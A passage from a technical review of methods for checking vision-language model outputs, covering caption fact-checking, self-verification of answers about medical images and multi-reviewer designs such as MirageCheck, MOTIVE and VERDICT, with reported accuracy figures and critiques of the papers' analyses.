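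Under this rule, the program's correct answer about the red door would stand, because the caption doesn't mention the door. A caption that is explicit but wrong could still replace a correct answer.

VLAgent also combines several vision models. To find an object, each model draws boxes around what it detects, and the system merges the boxes. It measures each model's agreement with the merged result by dividing the area that the two sets of boxes share by the total area they cover. It then groups the models by their average agreement and prefers the group that agrees most. In one case, the usual model mistook a serving tray for a cutting board, and two others outvoted it. This method can't correct a mistake that most of the models share.

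The team tested the additions on GQA, a set of questions about photographs, with four language models writing the programs.

| Version | GPT-3.5 | Llama | Mistral | GLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program only | 54.4% | 54.1% | 55.2% | 54.7% |
| With parser and caption check | 58.9% | 56.9% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
| With several vision models as well | 61.9% | 58.7% | 60.7% | 60.4% |

The parser and caption check together added 2.8 to 4.5 points, and combining vision models added another 1.8 to 3.0. Xu and colleagues never tested the caption check without the parser, so its own contribution is unknown. The caption check takes 4.0 seconds per question, compared with 3.2 for the basic program and less than 0.01 for the parser. Running the captioning alongside the program cuts the full system's time from 7.5 seconds to 5.1. If the parser produced most of the gain, the caption check would improve results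 too little to justify the time it takes.

The complete VLAgent system doesn't always beat a single model. Phi-3.5, a small vision-language model, scored 72.7% on GQA when asked directly, almost 11 points above VLAgent's best result. VLAgent beat Phi-3.5 by 9.6 points on NLVR2, which asks about pairs of photographs, and by 2.4 on MME.

### Checking the caption against the image

If captions are to serve as evidence, their own claims need checking. An early system for this was Woodpecker, which Yin, Fu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Woodpecker*. It works in five stages:

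1. GPT-3.5 lists the main objects mentioned in a model's description.
2. It writes questions about their attributes, while a fixed template asks whether each object is present and how many there are.
3. An object detector answers the questions about presence and number, and a vision model answers the rest.
4. The system turns the answers into statements about the image.
5. GPT-3.5 corrects the description to agree with these statements.

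The last stage again compares two texts, so an error by the detector becomes false evidence. One test asked 300 yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a picture, and the object was present in half of them. When the absent objects were chosen at random, Woodpecker reduced the number that the model LLaVA wrongly reported as present from 18 to 5. But the number of real objects correctly reported as present also fell, from 126 to 118 out of 150, so accuracy rose only from 86.0% to 87.7%.

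The gains were much larger for weak models, with MiniGPT-4 rising from 54.7% to 85.3%. After correction, all four models tested scored between 85% and 88%, regardless of their initial accuracy, which suggests that the final scores mostly reflect the detector's ability.

In *Toward Robust Hyper-Detailed Image Captioning*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2024) found that two common warning signs, low confidence and inconsistency between repeated captions, failed to reveal invented objects beyond about the 192nd token. They suspect that a model relies more on its own earlier text, and less on the image, as the caption grows. Asking the model about each object separately worked better. This method ranked an invented object as more suspicious than a real one 81% of the time, compared with 74% for inconsistency and 58% for confidence.

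Their system, CapMAS, therefore splits a caption into single claims. A vision-language model sees the image and one claim at a time, and judges whether the claim is true or false. A text model then removes the rejected claims from the caption. Each claim *u* gets a score based on the probabilities that the vision-language model assigns to the two answers:

*H*(*u*) = −log(max(*p*(True) − *p*(False), ε))

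ε is a tiny positive number that keeps the logarithm defined. The paper prints "min" instead of "max", but the formula works as described only with "max". A claim passes if *H*(*u*) is no higher than a threshold π, so lowering π makes the check stricter. If the two probabilities add up to 1, a threshold of 1.0 requires *p*(True) to be at least 68%, and a threshold of 0.3 requires at least 87%.

### Removing errors and losing true details

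Lee and colleagues measured both effects of this correction. *Factuality* is the share of a caption's claims that GPT-4o judges true from the image and a human-written caption. *Coverage* is the share of about 50 questions per image that a text model can answer from the caption alone. In each pair of columns below, one model both wrote the captions and checked the claims.

| Threshold π | LLaVA-NeXT-7B: factuality | Coverage | InternVL-Chat-V1.5: factuality | Coverage |
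|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 59.9% | 47.9% | 65.5% | 48.2% |
| 1.0 | 72.2% | 46.9% | 75.9% | 47.3% |
| 0.5 | 76.9% | 43.7% | 78.8% | 46.0% |
| 0.3 | 76.8% | 40.0% | 81.7% | 42.5% |

The most lenient setting raised factuality by 10 to 12 points and lowered coverage by about one point. Stricter settings lost more coverage for smaller gains in factuality. For LLaVA, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 lost 3.7 points of coverage without improving factuality.

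A checker with weaker vision than the captioning model deletes true details along with false ones. GPT-4V's captions started at 77.1% factuality and 53.5% coverage. With LLaVA-NeXT-13B as the checker, factuality rose to 85.3% but coverage fell to 48.4%. With InternVL as the checker, factuality rose to 82.1% and coverage did not change. When GPT-4V was asked to revise its own captions three times, factuality fell to 69.8% and coverage to 49.7%.

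The factuality scores call for some caution. When GPT-4o judged detailed captions written by people, it accepted only 62.8% of the claims, so if those captions were correct, it wrongly rejected about 37%. Lee and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o's limited understanding of images. CapMAS could therefore raise its score partly by deleting true details that GPT-4o would fail to recognise. As with MARCH's reward, a model can also score well by saying little. Idefics2-8B, which writes short captions, scored 85.2% on factuality, more than GPT-4V, but only 13.4% on coverage.

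Another way to manage the trade-off is to cap false rejections first, as Nie and colleagues did for mathematical proofs. In *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the model's internal attention patterns to check each object as the model mentions it. If an object looks invented, the system rewrites the caption from that point. Yang, Liu and colleagues choose the threshold for rejecting an object on separate images, so that the check accepts, for example, 90% of real objects.

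With LLaVA-1.5 on the AMBER test, the setting that accepts 90% of real objects lowered the share of mentioned objects that were invented from 7.8% to 4.4%, while coverage of real objects barely changed, from 51.0% to 50.8%. On the same test, Woodpecker had an invented share of 6.9% and coverage of 48.9%. Accepting only 70% of real objects lowered the invented share to 2.8%, but coverage fell to 38.2%. The 90% setting reduced coverage more with Qwen2-VL, from 68.4% to 55.6%.

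Newer captioning models make fewer errors, so correction improves their captions less. *ReflectCAP* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested CapMAS on eight models. The table below shows four of them before and after correction. The last column gives a score from −100 to 100, based on GPT-4.1 mini's comparison of the captions with those of three other models.

| Model | Factuality | Coverage | Head-to-head score |
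|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-4B | 64.1% → 72.2% | 54.9% → 53.3% | −54.3 → −46.7 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 72.5% → 78.6% | 57.8% → 57.5% | −24.0 → −15.0 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 78.9% → 83.1% | 62.6% → 57.2% | 21.2 → −14.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 79.2% → 81.0% | 72.5% → 72.0% | 87.3 → 87.0 |

Correction improved the overall standing of the weaker captions but not of the stronger ones. It also made captions slightly less useful as evidence. On 200 images sampled from CaptionQA, the share of questions a text model answered correctly fell from 74.5% to 73.6% with GPT-4.1 mini's captions, and from 74.9% to 74.0% with Qwen3-VL-8B's.

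To reduce omissions, Min and colleagues compare a model's captions for about 30 images with human-written ones and make two short lists, one of the errors the model tends to make and one of the details it tends to miss. For each new image, the model writes two captions, one using each list, and then merges them, favoring the more cautious caption when they conflict. GPT-4.1 nano's coverage rose from 62.6% to 67.2%, while its factuality fell from 78.9% to 78.0%. With GPT-4.1 mini's captions, accuracy on the CaptionQA sample rose from 74.5% to 81.8%.

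## Self-checking of answers about medical images

A verifier that has the image itself can look up details that a caption omits. The simplest verifier is the model that wrote the answer, working in a fresh session, because this requires no second model. The usual argument for self-checking is that checking an answer is easier than producing it. For example, a solution to an equation can be checked by substitution, even if finding it took many steps. *Verification Mirage* argues that checking is often no easier for questions about images. To check the answer "left lung" to a question about a tumour's location, a model has to find the tumour, just as it did to answer the question.

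### Most wrong answers pass

The study tested six open vision-language models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. Qwen3-VL, Gemma 4 and Phi-4-Multimodal are general-purpose models, while MedGemma, Lingshu and HuatuoGPT-Vision specialise in medicine. Each model answered questions from five datasets of medical images, and a language model marked the answers against reference answers. In a fresh session, each vision-language model then received the image, the question and its own unchanged answer, and had to judge the answer "correct" or "incorrect". The prompt had no "can't tell" option.

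On average, the models accepted 71.0% of wrong answers. False acceptance exceeded false rejection in 27 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset. The paper calls this pattern of frequent errors, mostly false acceptances, the *verification mirage*.

The balanced accuracy of 55% implies that the models also accepted about 81% of right answers, so acceptance was only weak evidence that an answer was right. In a sample the team used for a later experiment, 41% of the first answers were right. If users saw only the accepted answers, that share would rise to about 45%.

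Phi-4 often accepted two different answers to the same question. The team took 255 answers that Phi-4 had accepted and asked it to judge a different answer to each question. It also accepted the second answer in 187 cases. When one answer was "yes" and the other "no", it accepted both in 63 of 68 cases.

Answers about medical images seem especially hard to check. Across five vision-language models, false acceptance rates were 22 to 34 points higher on medical test sets than on general ones.

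### A preference for their own errors

To test whether models are especially lenient towards their own errors, the team had each of the six models judge the wrong answers of all six without knowing which model had written them. This produced 122,364 judgements of 20,394 wrong answers. Because a lenient verifier accepts many wrong answers regardless of which model wrote them, the team used a statistical model to adjust for each verifier's general leniency. The model also adjusted for how readily verifiers in general accept each model's errors.

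The result is an odds ratio: the odds that a verifier accepts its own wrong answer, divided by the odds that it accepts another model's wrong answer. The ratio ranged from 2.32 to 8.53 across all six models. If a verifier accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers, a ratio of 2.32 means it accepts about 78% of its own, and 8.53 means about 93%.

A model might favour all its own answers, right or wrong, so these ratios alone don't show that the preference is specific to errors. The team therefore ran a smaller test with 1,200 answers, half of them right. The last two columns show how many percentage points more often each verifier accepted its own answers than other models' answers.

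| Verifier | Odds ratio for its own errors | Preference when wrong | Preference when right |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 8.53 | 13.0 | 14.0 |
| Gemma 4 | 5.38 | 36.0 | 10.0 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision | 4.36 | 18.1 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-VL | 3.17 | 14.0 | 13.1 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 5.8 | 12.9 |
| Lingshu | 2.32 | 18.7 | 4.8 |

On average, the models' preference for their own answers was 7.1 points stronger when those answers were wrong (95% interval 2.2 to 12.0). Much of this comes from Gemma, without which the average is 3.3 points. MedGemma has the highest odds ratio but favours its right answers as much as its wrong ones, so a general preference for its own answers could explain its result. A general preference mostly makes a verifier more lenient, while a stronger preference for wrong answers also makes it worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

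Using a different model as the verifier helps only partly. In an earlier version of *Verification Mirage*, doing so lowered false acceptance by roughly 12 to 20 points, depending on the type of question, but lowered total verifier errors by only 2 to 5 points because extra false rejections offset most of the gain. Replacing a general model with a medical one of the same size also reduced false acceptance, but the rate stayed above 50% for every type of question.

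### Looking again and hiding the answer

One possible explanation for the mirage is that the verifier attends too little to the image. The earlier version of the paper favoured this explanation because the models attended less to the image when checking than when answering.

To test whether the verifier used the image, the team replaced each image with the most similar one from the same dataset, usually one paired with the same type of question. The verifier still accepted 66.4% of the wrong answers it had accepted before, and 70.4% of the right ones. The image therefore influenced some verdicts, but almost equally for right and wrong answers. The unchanged verdicts don't prove that the verifier ignored the image, because the replacement may show the same condition.

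The team tested a more practical remedy, directing the verifier to the right part of the image, on 194 cases from SLAKE, a dataset that includes boxes around the relevant regions. Marking the region lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 7.6 points and of right answers by 6.4. Cropping the image to the region lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 13.7 points and of right answers by 23.8. Neither method clearly improved the verifier's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. However, the cases came from only 42 groups of images, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

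Another explanation is that seeing a proposed answer sways the verifier. The team therefore had each model answer the question again without showing it the first answer. When the first answer was wrong, the new one repeated the error or was compatible with it in 79.0% of cases. In a stricter count of 1,503 wrong answers, the second attempt was right for only 125 (8.3%).

As with MARCH, hiding the first answer doesn't help when the same model repeats its mistake. In another test, each model answered nine times with randomness turned off, and the system accepted the original answer if enough of the repeats agreed with it. The system accepted 99.6% of wrong answers. MARCH's blind checker at least receives narrower questions than the original question.

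*V-Loop* (Jin, Liao and Xia, 2026) checks a model's answer by reversing the question. If the model places a collapsed lung (a pneumothorax) in the left upper lung, the system asks which abnormality is present there. It accepts the original answer only if the reply is "pneumothorax". Jin and colleagues report that this detects errors better than methods based on the model's uncertainty.

The reversed question still includes the proposed location and implies that something is wrong there. V-Loop also steers the model's attention towards the parts of the image that it used the first time, so a model that relied on the wrong area is likely to do so again. Some questions, such as which type of scan an image shows, can't be reversed, so V-Loop rewords and repeats them. This is close to the repetition that failed in *Verification Mirage*.

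### MirageCheck

Neither remedy provides an observation that depends on which answer is right. MirageCheck, the study's own method, tries to obtain one. It uses the same model throughout and rechecks only the answers that the plain check accepted.

In an invented example, a model must say which half of a scan contains a tumour. It answers "right", and the plain check accepts the answer.

1. **Contrast.** The model answers again without seeing its first answer, and this time gives "left". It then compares the two answers, without the image, and writes a neutral question that would separate them: "How far is the centre of the tumour from the left edge, as a share of the image's width?"
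2. **Measure.** In a fresh session, the model sees the image and this question but neither answer. It replies "about 30%", and the system stores this observation.
3. **Bind.** In another session, the model receives the stored observation and the two answers in random order. It doesn't know which answer came first. It picks "left" as the better match, so the system withdraws its acceptance of "right".

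The second answer helps define the test but doesn't count as a vote. If the measurement had been 70%, the model should have picked "right" and the acceptance would have stood.

The team tested the underlying idea on 40 images with questions similar to this one. Five models judged proposed answers, sometimes with an extra fact about the position of a marked region. For a left-or-right question, the relevant fact is the region's horizontal position and the irrelevant one is its vertical position. The models judged correctly in 48% of cases without an extra fact, 44% with the irrelevant fact and 57% with the relevant one.

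This supports the idea that the evidence has to be relevant to the difference between the answers. But the models still failed to give a correct verdict in 43% of cases, even though the relevant fact fully determines the answer. These models are therefore also weak at matching evidence to an answer, as in the Bind step.

### Results and lost right answers

The strongest competing method was Self-Grounded Verification, which Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) developed in *Let's Think in Two Steps* for judging software agents and robots. The verifier describes what success would look like before it sees what the agent did, then judges the result against that description. Andrade and colleagues found a similar bias towards acceptance in more than 13 families of models.

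In the main results of *Verification Mirage*, Self-Grounded Verification had a false acceptance rate of 58.9% and a balanced accuracy of 57.8%, compared with 39.5% and 61.2% for MirageCheck. The appendix's results for each model average out to a smaller reduction in false acceptance, which matches the 14.6 points reported in the abstract. The false rejection rates below are calculated from the other two columns.

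| Method | False acceptance | False rejection | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-check | 71.0% | 18.6% | 55.2% |
| Self-Grounded Verification | 59.4% | 26.1% | 57.3% |
| MirageCheck | 44.8% | 35.5% | 59.8% |

MirageCheck rejects nearly twice as many right answers as the plain check. The main results imply a slightly higher false rejection rate, about 38%. Some increase is unavoidable because a method that rechecks only accepted answers can't restore right answers that the plain check rejected. Qwen3-VL with MirageCheck accepted 29% of wrong answers but rejected 46% of right ones.

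The method is still somewhat selective, since it withdrew about 37% of the plain check's false acceptances and 21% of its correct ones. If 41% of answers are right before any check, as in the later sample, about half of the accepted answers would be right, compared with 45% under the plain check.

The trade-off would be worse with a more accurate model. If a model got 900 of 1,000 answers right and the verifier's error rates stayed the same, MirageCheck would reject about 26 more wrong answers and 152 more right ones than the plain check.

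The team ran two controls on PMC-VQA, a dataset of figures from medical papers, to test whether MirageCheck was merely stricter. One control withdrew acceptances at random, and the other withdrew an acceptance whenever the model gave a different answer on a second attempt.

| Method | False acceptance | False rejection | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-check | 72.5% | 14.8% | 56.4% |
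| Random withdrawal | 66.3% | 23.1% | 55.3% |
| Withdrawal if the second answer differs | 64.9% | 18.7% | 58.2% |
| MirageCheck | 40.3% | 31.4% | 64.2% |

The paper describes the random control as withdrawing as many acceptances as MirageCheck, but the figures don't fit this. Random withdrawal removed about 9% of the false acceptances and 10% of the correct ones, while MirageCheck removed 44% and 19%. The conclusion still holds, because withdrawing a share of acceptances at random shrinks the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers by the same share, so it can't raise balanced accuracy on average. A harder control would withdraw the acceptances where the plain verifier reported the least confidence.

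The other control shows that comparing two attempts has some value, even though most errors recur. MirageCheck withdrew far more acceptances than a rule that withdraws acceptance of every answer a second attempt contradicts. It must therefore also withdraw some answers that a plain second attempt would repeat, or find its rival answers some way other than a plain second attempt.

MirageCheck made about nine model requests per answer on two of the datasets. On a sample from two datasets, a majority vote of nine plain checks accepted 76% of wrong answers, compared with 56% for MirageCheck. This is only weak evidence that MirageCheck's advantage comes from more than extra computation, because the team turned randomness off, and nine identical requests then add little.

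Showing the model both answers during MirageCheck's Measure step, instead of hiding them, raised false acceptance on the PathVQA dataset by 3.0 points (interval 0.6 to 5.6). Hiding an answer can therefore help when the checker has a narrow question to answer, but the effect is small, so most of MirageCheck's gain must come from something else.

MirageCheck had higher balanced accuracy than Self-Grounded Verification in 23 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset, and lower in six. Five of those six were on MedXpert-QA, whose expert-level questions may depend more on medical knowledge than on a visible difference. The paper notes that the method can't settle questions that require a patient's history or laboratory results.

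### Verdicts reused as feedback

A false acceptance can do more damage when a system uses the verdict to revise the answer. The team tested this with a five-turn loop. In each turn, the verifier judges the current answer, and the model that wrote it receives the verdict and explanation before answering again. The team followed 6,000 answers, 200 for each combination of model and dataset.

Accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6% with the plain check, so the loop made more right answers wrong than it corrected. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers ended up wrong and accepted, and only 1.5% to 5.9% became right. The prompt may have contributed to the loss of right answers because it asks for "a corrected answer" whatever the verdict, so a model could be asked to correct a right answer that the verifier had just accepted.

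With MirageCheck as the verifier, accuracy after five rounds of checking and rewriting was 41.3%, almost the same as at the start. Nearly half of MirageCheck's 2.7-point advantage over the plain check came from two of the 30 combinations, Qwen3-VL and Phi-4 on the VQA-RAD dataset.

The share of initially wrong answers that were falsely accepted at least once over the five turns fell from 87.7% to 42.7%. This figure is hard to reconcile with the earlier single-check test, in which MirageCheck accepted 38% of Phi-4's wrong answers. In the loop, it falsely accepted no more than 3% of them on any dataset, although the first turn judges the same kind of frozen answer. The loop may have used a stricter version of MirageCheck or counted failed replies as rejections. With MedGemma, MirageCheck had a higher false acceptance rate than the plain check on three of the five datasets.

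Some apparent gains from self-correction come from the way researchers score it. In *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding*, Tripathy and Krishnan (2026) trained a small Qwen model to draw a box around an object described in words. They then showed the model its box on the image and had it revise the box twice. Accuracy seemed to rise from 79.6% for the untrained model to 82.0%. But the 82.0% was calculated from the best of the three boxes for each image, and choosing the best box requires knowing the correct one.

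| How the trained model's box is chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best of the three boxes, using the answer key | 82.0% |
| First box, with no correction | 79.4% |
| Stop when the box barely changes | 75.6% |
| Last box | 73.9% |

Without the answer key, the best policy was not to iterate. The model sometimes drew a better box but couldn't identify it. Its confidence that a box was correct had a correlation of only 0.22 with whether it was. Unlike the medical verifiers, this model was not generally lenient, and even for correct boxes it estimated the probability of being correct at about 40% on average. A self-check can therefore fail without a bias towards acceptance, because the model can't distinguish its good answers from its bad ones.

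### Larger models and outside evidence

All six models in *Verification Mirage* are small, and even with MirageCheck their balanced accuracy was only about 10 points above chance. Larger models may check images much better, but research on text suggests that they could still favor their own errors.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models with up to 72 billion parameters on nine sets of text problems. It measured a verifier's benefit as the share of accepted answers that were right minus the share of all answers that were right. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking those of other model families. Models that solved more problems accepted more of their own wrong answers but slightly fewer of those from other families. Lu and colleagues suggest that newer reasoning models gain little from a separate self-check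 because they already check their work while solving.

Two other text studies found a similar pattern when models compared their own answers with alternatives. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) found that larger judges were more accurate overall but lost more accuracy when their own answer was wrong. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that stronger models were more likely to prefer their own wrong answer to a right one, although reasoning at length before judging reduced this.

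Outside evidence may help more than a larger model. In *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs*, Tayebi Arasteh, Joodaki and colleagues (2026) trained text models to check statements about chest X-rays. Each checker reads the radiology report and a cited passage from a medical reference site, but doesn't see the image. It is meant to accept a statement only if the report agrees with it and the passage supports it. With the threshold set to accept 90% of supported test examples, the checkers accepted an average of 23.9% of AI-written statements that the report contradicted. The checkers included small text classifiers and a model with 8 billion parameters, so their advantage did not depend on size.

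The training examples also mattered. Checkers trained without statements that contradicted a report accepted 83.0% of such statements, even though they passed the usual tests, which change or remove the cited passage but leave the report unchanged. These results aren't directly comparable with MirageCheck's, because the checkers were trained for the task and judged simple statements about whether a finding was present. The method also needs a reliable report, which normally exists only after a radiologist has read the image.

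## Several reviewers for one image answer

Each medical model in the previous section checked an answer with a single prompt, and the wording of such a prompt can affect accuracy. In *When to Rethink*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a small Qwen model check its own answers to questions about everyday photographs and try again whenever the check failed. Final accuracy ranged from 47.2% to 52.4% across five prompts, and the best prompt for photographs was not the best for tables. Letting the model write its own checking questions did not help, and accuracy fell as it wrote more of them.

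Several designs from 2026 check an answer about an image in more than one way. Some give one model different prompts, while others use different models or compare the parts of the image each verdict is based on.

### Five checks and one score

MOTIVE, the method that Zhu's team developed, puts five yes-or-no checks to the model that wrote the answer:

1. Is the answer correct?
2. Does visible evidence in the image support it?
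3. Working back from the answer, can the model find the evidence that the answer requires?
4. Does the answer fit the question and the scene as a whole?
5. Does the answer survive a deliberate search for mistakes?

For each check, the system records *pₖ*, the probability that the model assigns to "yes". The reliability score is the mean:

*s* = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + *p*₄ + *p*₅) / 5

The system accepts the answer if *s* is at least 0.5. Otherwise it tells the model that a verifier disagrees and asks it to think again. The model gets at most three attempts, and the system returns the third whatever its score. In one example, the model had to read a percentage from a financial table. It answered 1.39%, then 2.52%, then the correct 3.14%, with scores of 0.27, 0.44 and 0.82.

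The team trains the model to make these scores match the truth, using three loss terms:

- **View loss:** −log *pₖ* if the answer is right and −log(1 − *pₖ*) if it is wrong, averaged over the five checks.
- **Aggregate loss:** the same formula applied to the combined score *s*.
- **Calibration loss:** (*s* − *z*)², where *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

For a wrong answer scored 0.9, the aggregate loss is 2.30 and the calibration loss is 0.81. At a score of 0.6, they are 0.92 and 0.36. The verification loss is the view loss plus the aggregate loss plus a tenth of the calibration loss. The team adds a tenth of that total to an ordinary reinforcement learning loss, which rewards right final answers and deducts 0.05 for each extra attempt.

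The table shows average accuracy on five sets of questions, about photographs, charts, tables, school science and medical scans.

| Model | No check | One check, no training | MOTIVE with a majority vote | MOTIVE with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 55.1% | 57.5% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 60.5% | 63.6% | 68.2% | 68.6% |
| InternVL3-2B | 56.5% | 59.4% | 64.8% | 65.2% |

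Averaging, which lets two confident checks outweigh three doubtful ones, beat a majority vote on every set, but only by about 0.4 points overall.

### Different views or more training

To isolate the effect of variety, Zhu and colleagues kept the number of checks at five. They started with five copies of the first check and replaced the copies one by one with different checks. Accuracy generally rose, though the later replacements helped less.

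The baseline was five copies of one prompt, which should give the same probability five times and so amount to a single check. The team used the first check, which was the weakest. Used alone with the 3B model, it averaged 58.2%, while the others averaged 60.2% to 60.9%, so some of the rise may come from better prompts. Five copies of the best check would have been a stricter baseline.

Another test with InternVL3-2B used one, three or five checks drawn at random from the list, and average accuracy was 63.0%, 64.3% and 65.2%, respectively. Going from one check to five added 2.2 of the 8.7 points that MOTIVE gained over the model with no check. The other 6.5 points come from some mixture of training, having any check at all and getting extra attempts. The paper's breakdown can't separate these, because its row for reinforcement learning without the verification losses exactly matches the untrained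 model's scores on all five sets for all three models. Training is unlikely to leave all 15 scores unchanged, so the row probably shows the untrained model.

The team's theoretical argument for variety uses the same formula as the effective number of votes, in another form. If each check's error has variance at most σ² and any two errors have correlation at most ρ, the expected squared error of the mean of *K* checks is at most

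σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*K*)

With ρ at 0.5, five checks reduce this limit to 60% of its value for one check, and no number of checks can reduce it below 50%. The formula assumes that each check is right on average. If all five are biased towards acceptance, as the single checks of medical images were, averaging does not remove the bias.

MOTIVE correctly chose whether to accept an answer or rethink it in 77% to 80% of cases, compared with 69% to 72% for a single untrained check. Zhu and colleagues don't divide the errors into false acceptances and false rejections, or count how many right answers became wrong after another attempt.

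The team reports that MOTIVE needs fewer turns, an average of 2.3 per question with the 3B model instead of 2.6. But a MOTIVE turn contains one answer and five checks, so this would mean about 14 model calls per question instead of about five. The team may, however, have counted the check itself as a turn, which would fit its other figures better. On the school science questions, the average was 2.14 turns with a limit of three. If each turn were a full attempt, the system would have accepted at most 43% of first answers, yet the untrained model gets 80% of those questions right, and the team reports that 86% of the decisions on them were correct.

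### Reviewers that move towards agreement

*VERDICT* (Sinha, Tilaganji and colleagues, 2026) reviews each step of the reasoning before the model continues. The answering model writes three possible next steps, and three reviewers score each one from 0 to 1. The visual reviewer checks whether the image shows what the step mentions, the logical reviewer checks whether the step follows from the earlier ones, and the contextual reviewer checks whether it stays on the question. All three reviewers are copies of the answering model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with different prompts. The same arrangement gave Ji's text reviewers heavily overlapping errors.

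The reviewers never see each other's scores. A program adjusts the scores afterwards, as if each reviewer wanted to agree with the others without straying far from its own opinion. If *rᵢ* is a reviewer's original score, *sᵢ* its adjusted score and *mᵢ* the mean adjusted score of the other two, its payoff is

*uᵢ* = −(*sᵢ* − *mᵢ*)² − *λᵢ*(*sᵢ* − *rᵢ*)²

The first term penalises disagreement, and the second penalises a change of mind. The weight *λᵢ* sets the reviewer's stubbornness, which is 1.5 for the visual reviewer, 1.0 for the logical one and 0.8 for the contextual one. The payoff is highest when

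*sᵢ* = (*mᵢ* + *λᵢrᵢ*) / (1 + *λᵢ*)

Solving the three equations together gives a Nash equilibrium, a set of scores where no reviewer can gain by changing only its own score.

Suppose the question is whether the lighthouse in a photograph is still in use, and a proposed step is "The door is red, so the lighthouse is still in use." The door is red and the step is on topic, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The scores below come from the paper's numerical example.

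| Reviewer | Stubbornness | Original score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | 1.5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Logical | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Contextual | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| *Mean* | | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| *Average distance from the mean* | | 0.27 | 0.11 |

For the visual reviewer, the other two adjusted scores average 0.66, which gives (0.66 + 1.5 × 0.90) / 2.5 = 0.80. VERDICT accepts a step if the adjusted mean is above 0.6 and the average distance is below 0.1, so it rejects this one. Three scores of 0.7 have the same original mean but would pass.

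VERDICT picks the accepted step with the highest mean. If it accepts none, which happens at about 15% of steps, it picks the step with the highest mean minus distance.

### Testing the adjustment

The team compared VERDICT with simpler rules that used the same reviewers. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks, which cover spatial relations, counting, diagrams and general visual reasoning.

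| How the system chooses each step | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One continuation, no review | 66.31% |
| Random choice among three | 66.87% |
| Majority of reviewers above 0.5, then highest mean | 67.13% |
| Low variance between reviewers, then highest mean | 67.65% |
| Highest mean | 68.70% |
| VERDICT | 70.15% |

Extra samples alone added about 0.6 points. Scoring them and taking the highest mean added another 1.8, and VERDICT's adjustment and filter added 1.5 more. Each step takes 12 model calls instead of one: three to write the continuations and nine to score them. Running time rises only by a factor of 3.8 because each score is just a few tokens long. Writing the continuations accounts for 3.0 of that 3.8.

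Only the unequal weights make the game-theoretic adjustment more than a simple rescaling. If all three reviewers had a stubbornness of 1, the adjustment would multiply every score's distance from the mean by 0.4. A limit of 0.1 on the adjusted scores would then be the same as a limit of 0.25 on the original ones, so the game would be unnecessary.

Sinha and colleagues tried filtering on the original scores, and accuracy was 1.3 to 3.0 points lower than VERDICT's on the four benchmarks they report. That filter also rejected more candidates. If they kept the limit at 0.1, it was about two and a half times as strict, which could explain the lower accuracy.

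Accuracy also depends on which reviewer gets which weight. On 3DSRBench, a test of spatial relations in three dimensions, swapping the visual and contextual weights lowered accuracy from 59.0% to 57.3%. Choosing the candidate with the highest mean score gave 58.3%. Ranking all the candidates without rejecting any gave 60.3%, better than the full method.

Disagreement is a weak sign of error. The paper's figures imply that on 3DSRBench, the filter rejected about 18% of candidate steps on questions the system later answered correctly and accepted about 72% of candidate steps on questions it got wrong. These are not exact error rates for single steps, because a sound step can belong to a chain that fails later.

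The paper doesn't report how many correct answers VERDICT changed to wrong ones. Average accuracy rose on all six benchmarks, but those gains are net of any such changes. When the team used reviewers with only 2 billion parameters on 3DSRBench, accuracy fell 0.4 points below the level without review, so the method spoiled slightly more answers than it corrected.

An earlier paper by Sinha, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026), *A Nash Equilibrium Framework for Training-Free Multimodal Step Verification*, used the same formula and weights but reported a much larger gain on CV-Bench-2D, which tests counting and spatial relations. Accuracy rose from 49.3% to 71.5%. In *VERDICT*, the same unaided model starts at 74.3% and reaches 79.2%, so most of the earlier gain reflects a low starting score. LLaVA-Critic, a rival critic trained on labelled data, scores 67.5% in both papers, which is about 18 points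 above the unaided model in the earlier paper but about 7 points below it in *VERDICT*.

The earlier paper also tested different minimum mean scores on about 50 questions and interpreted the results as a U-shaped curve. Two of these minimums, 1 and 10, are the same procedure, because no score can exceed 1 and the system rejects every candidate under both. But one scored 60.8% and the other 70.6%, so chance can produce a 10-point difference in this test, as large as any on the curve. In *VERDICT*, both settings score about 60.6%.

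### Agreeing on where to look

Reviewers can agree on an answer while relying on different parts of the image. *Seeing Before Agreeing* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) examined this with three models, Qwen3-VL-32B, GLM-4.6V-Flash and InternVL3.5-38B. Each model answered 300 questions about visual details and drew boxes around its evidence.

| Answers | Boxes | Questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
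| All three agree | Match | 107 | 86.0% |
| All three agree | Differ | 85 | 77.6% |
| Not all agree | Differ | 108 | 52.8% |

Unanimous answers were right more often when the boxes matched, but the difference was 8 points, with a margin of error of about 11 points. Disagreement about the answer was a much stronger sign of a wrong answer than mismatched boxes were.

The team's system, EAGLE, uses both signals:

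1. A small text model decides whether the question concerns one object, a relation between objects, the whole scene or a fine detail such as printed text. The three vision models get matching instructions for drawing boxes.
2. Each vision model gives an answer, its boxes and a short claim about how the boxed regions support the answer.
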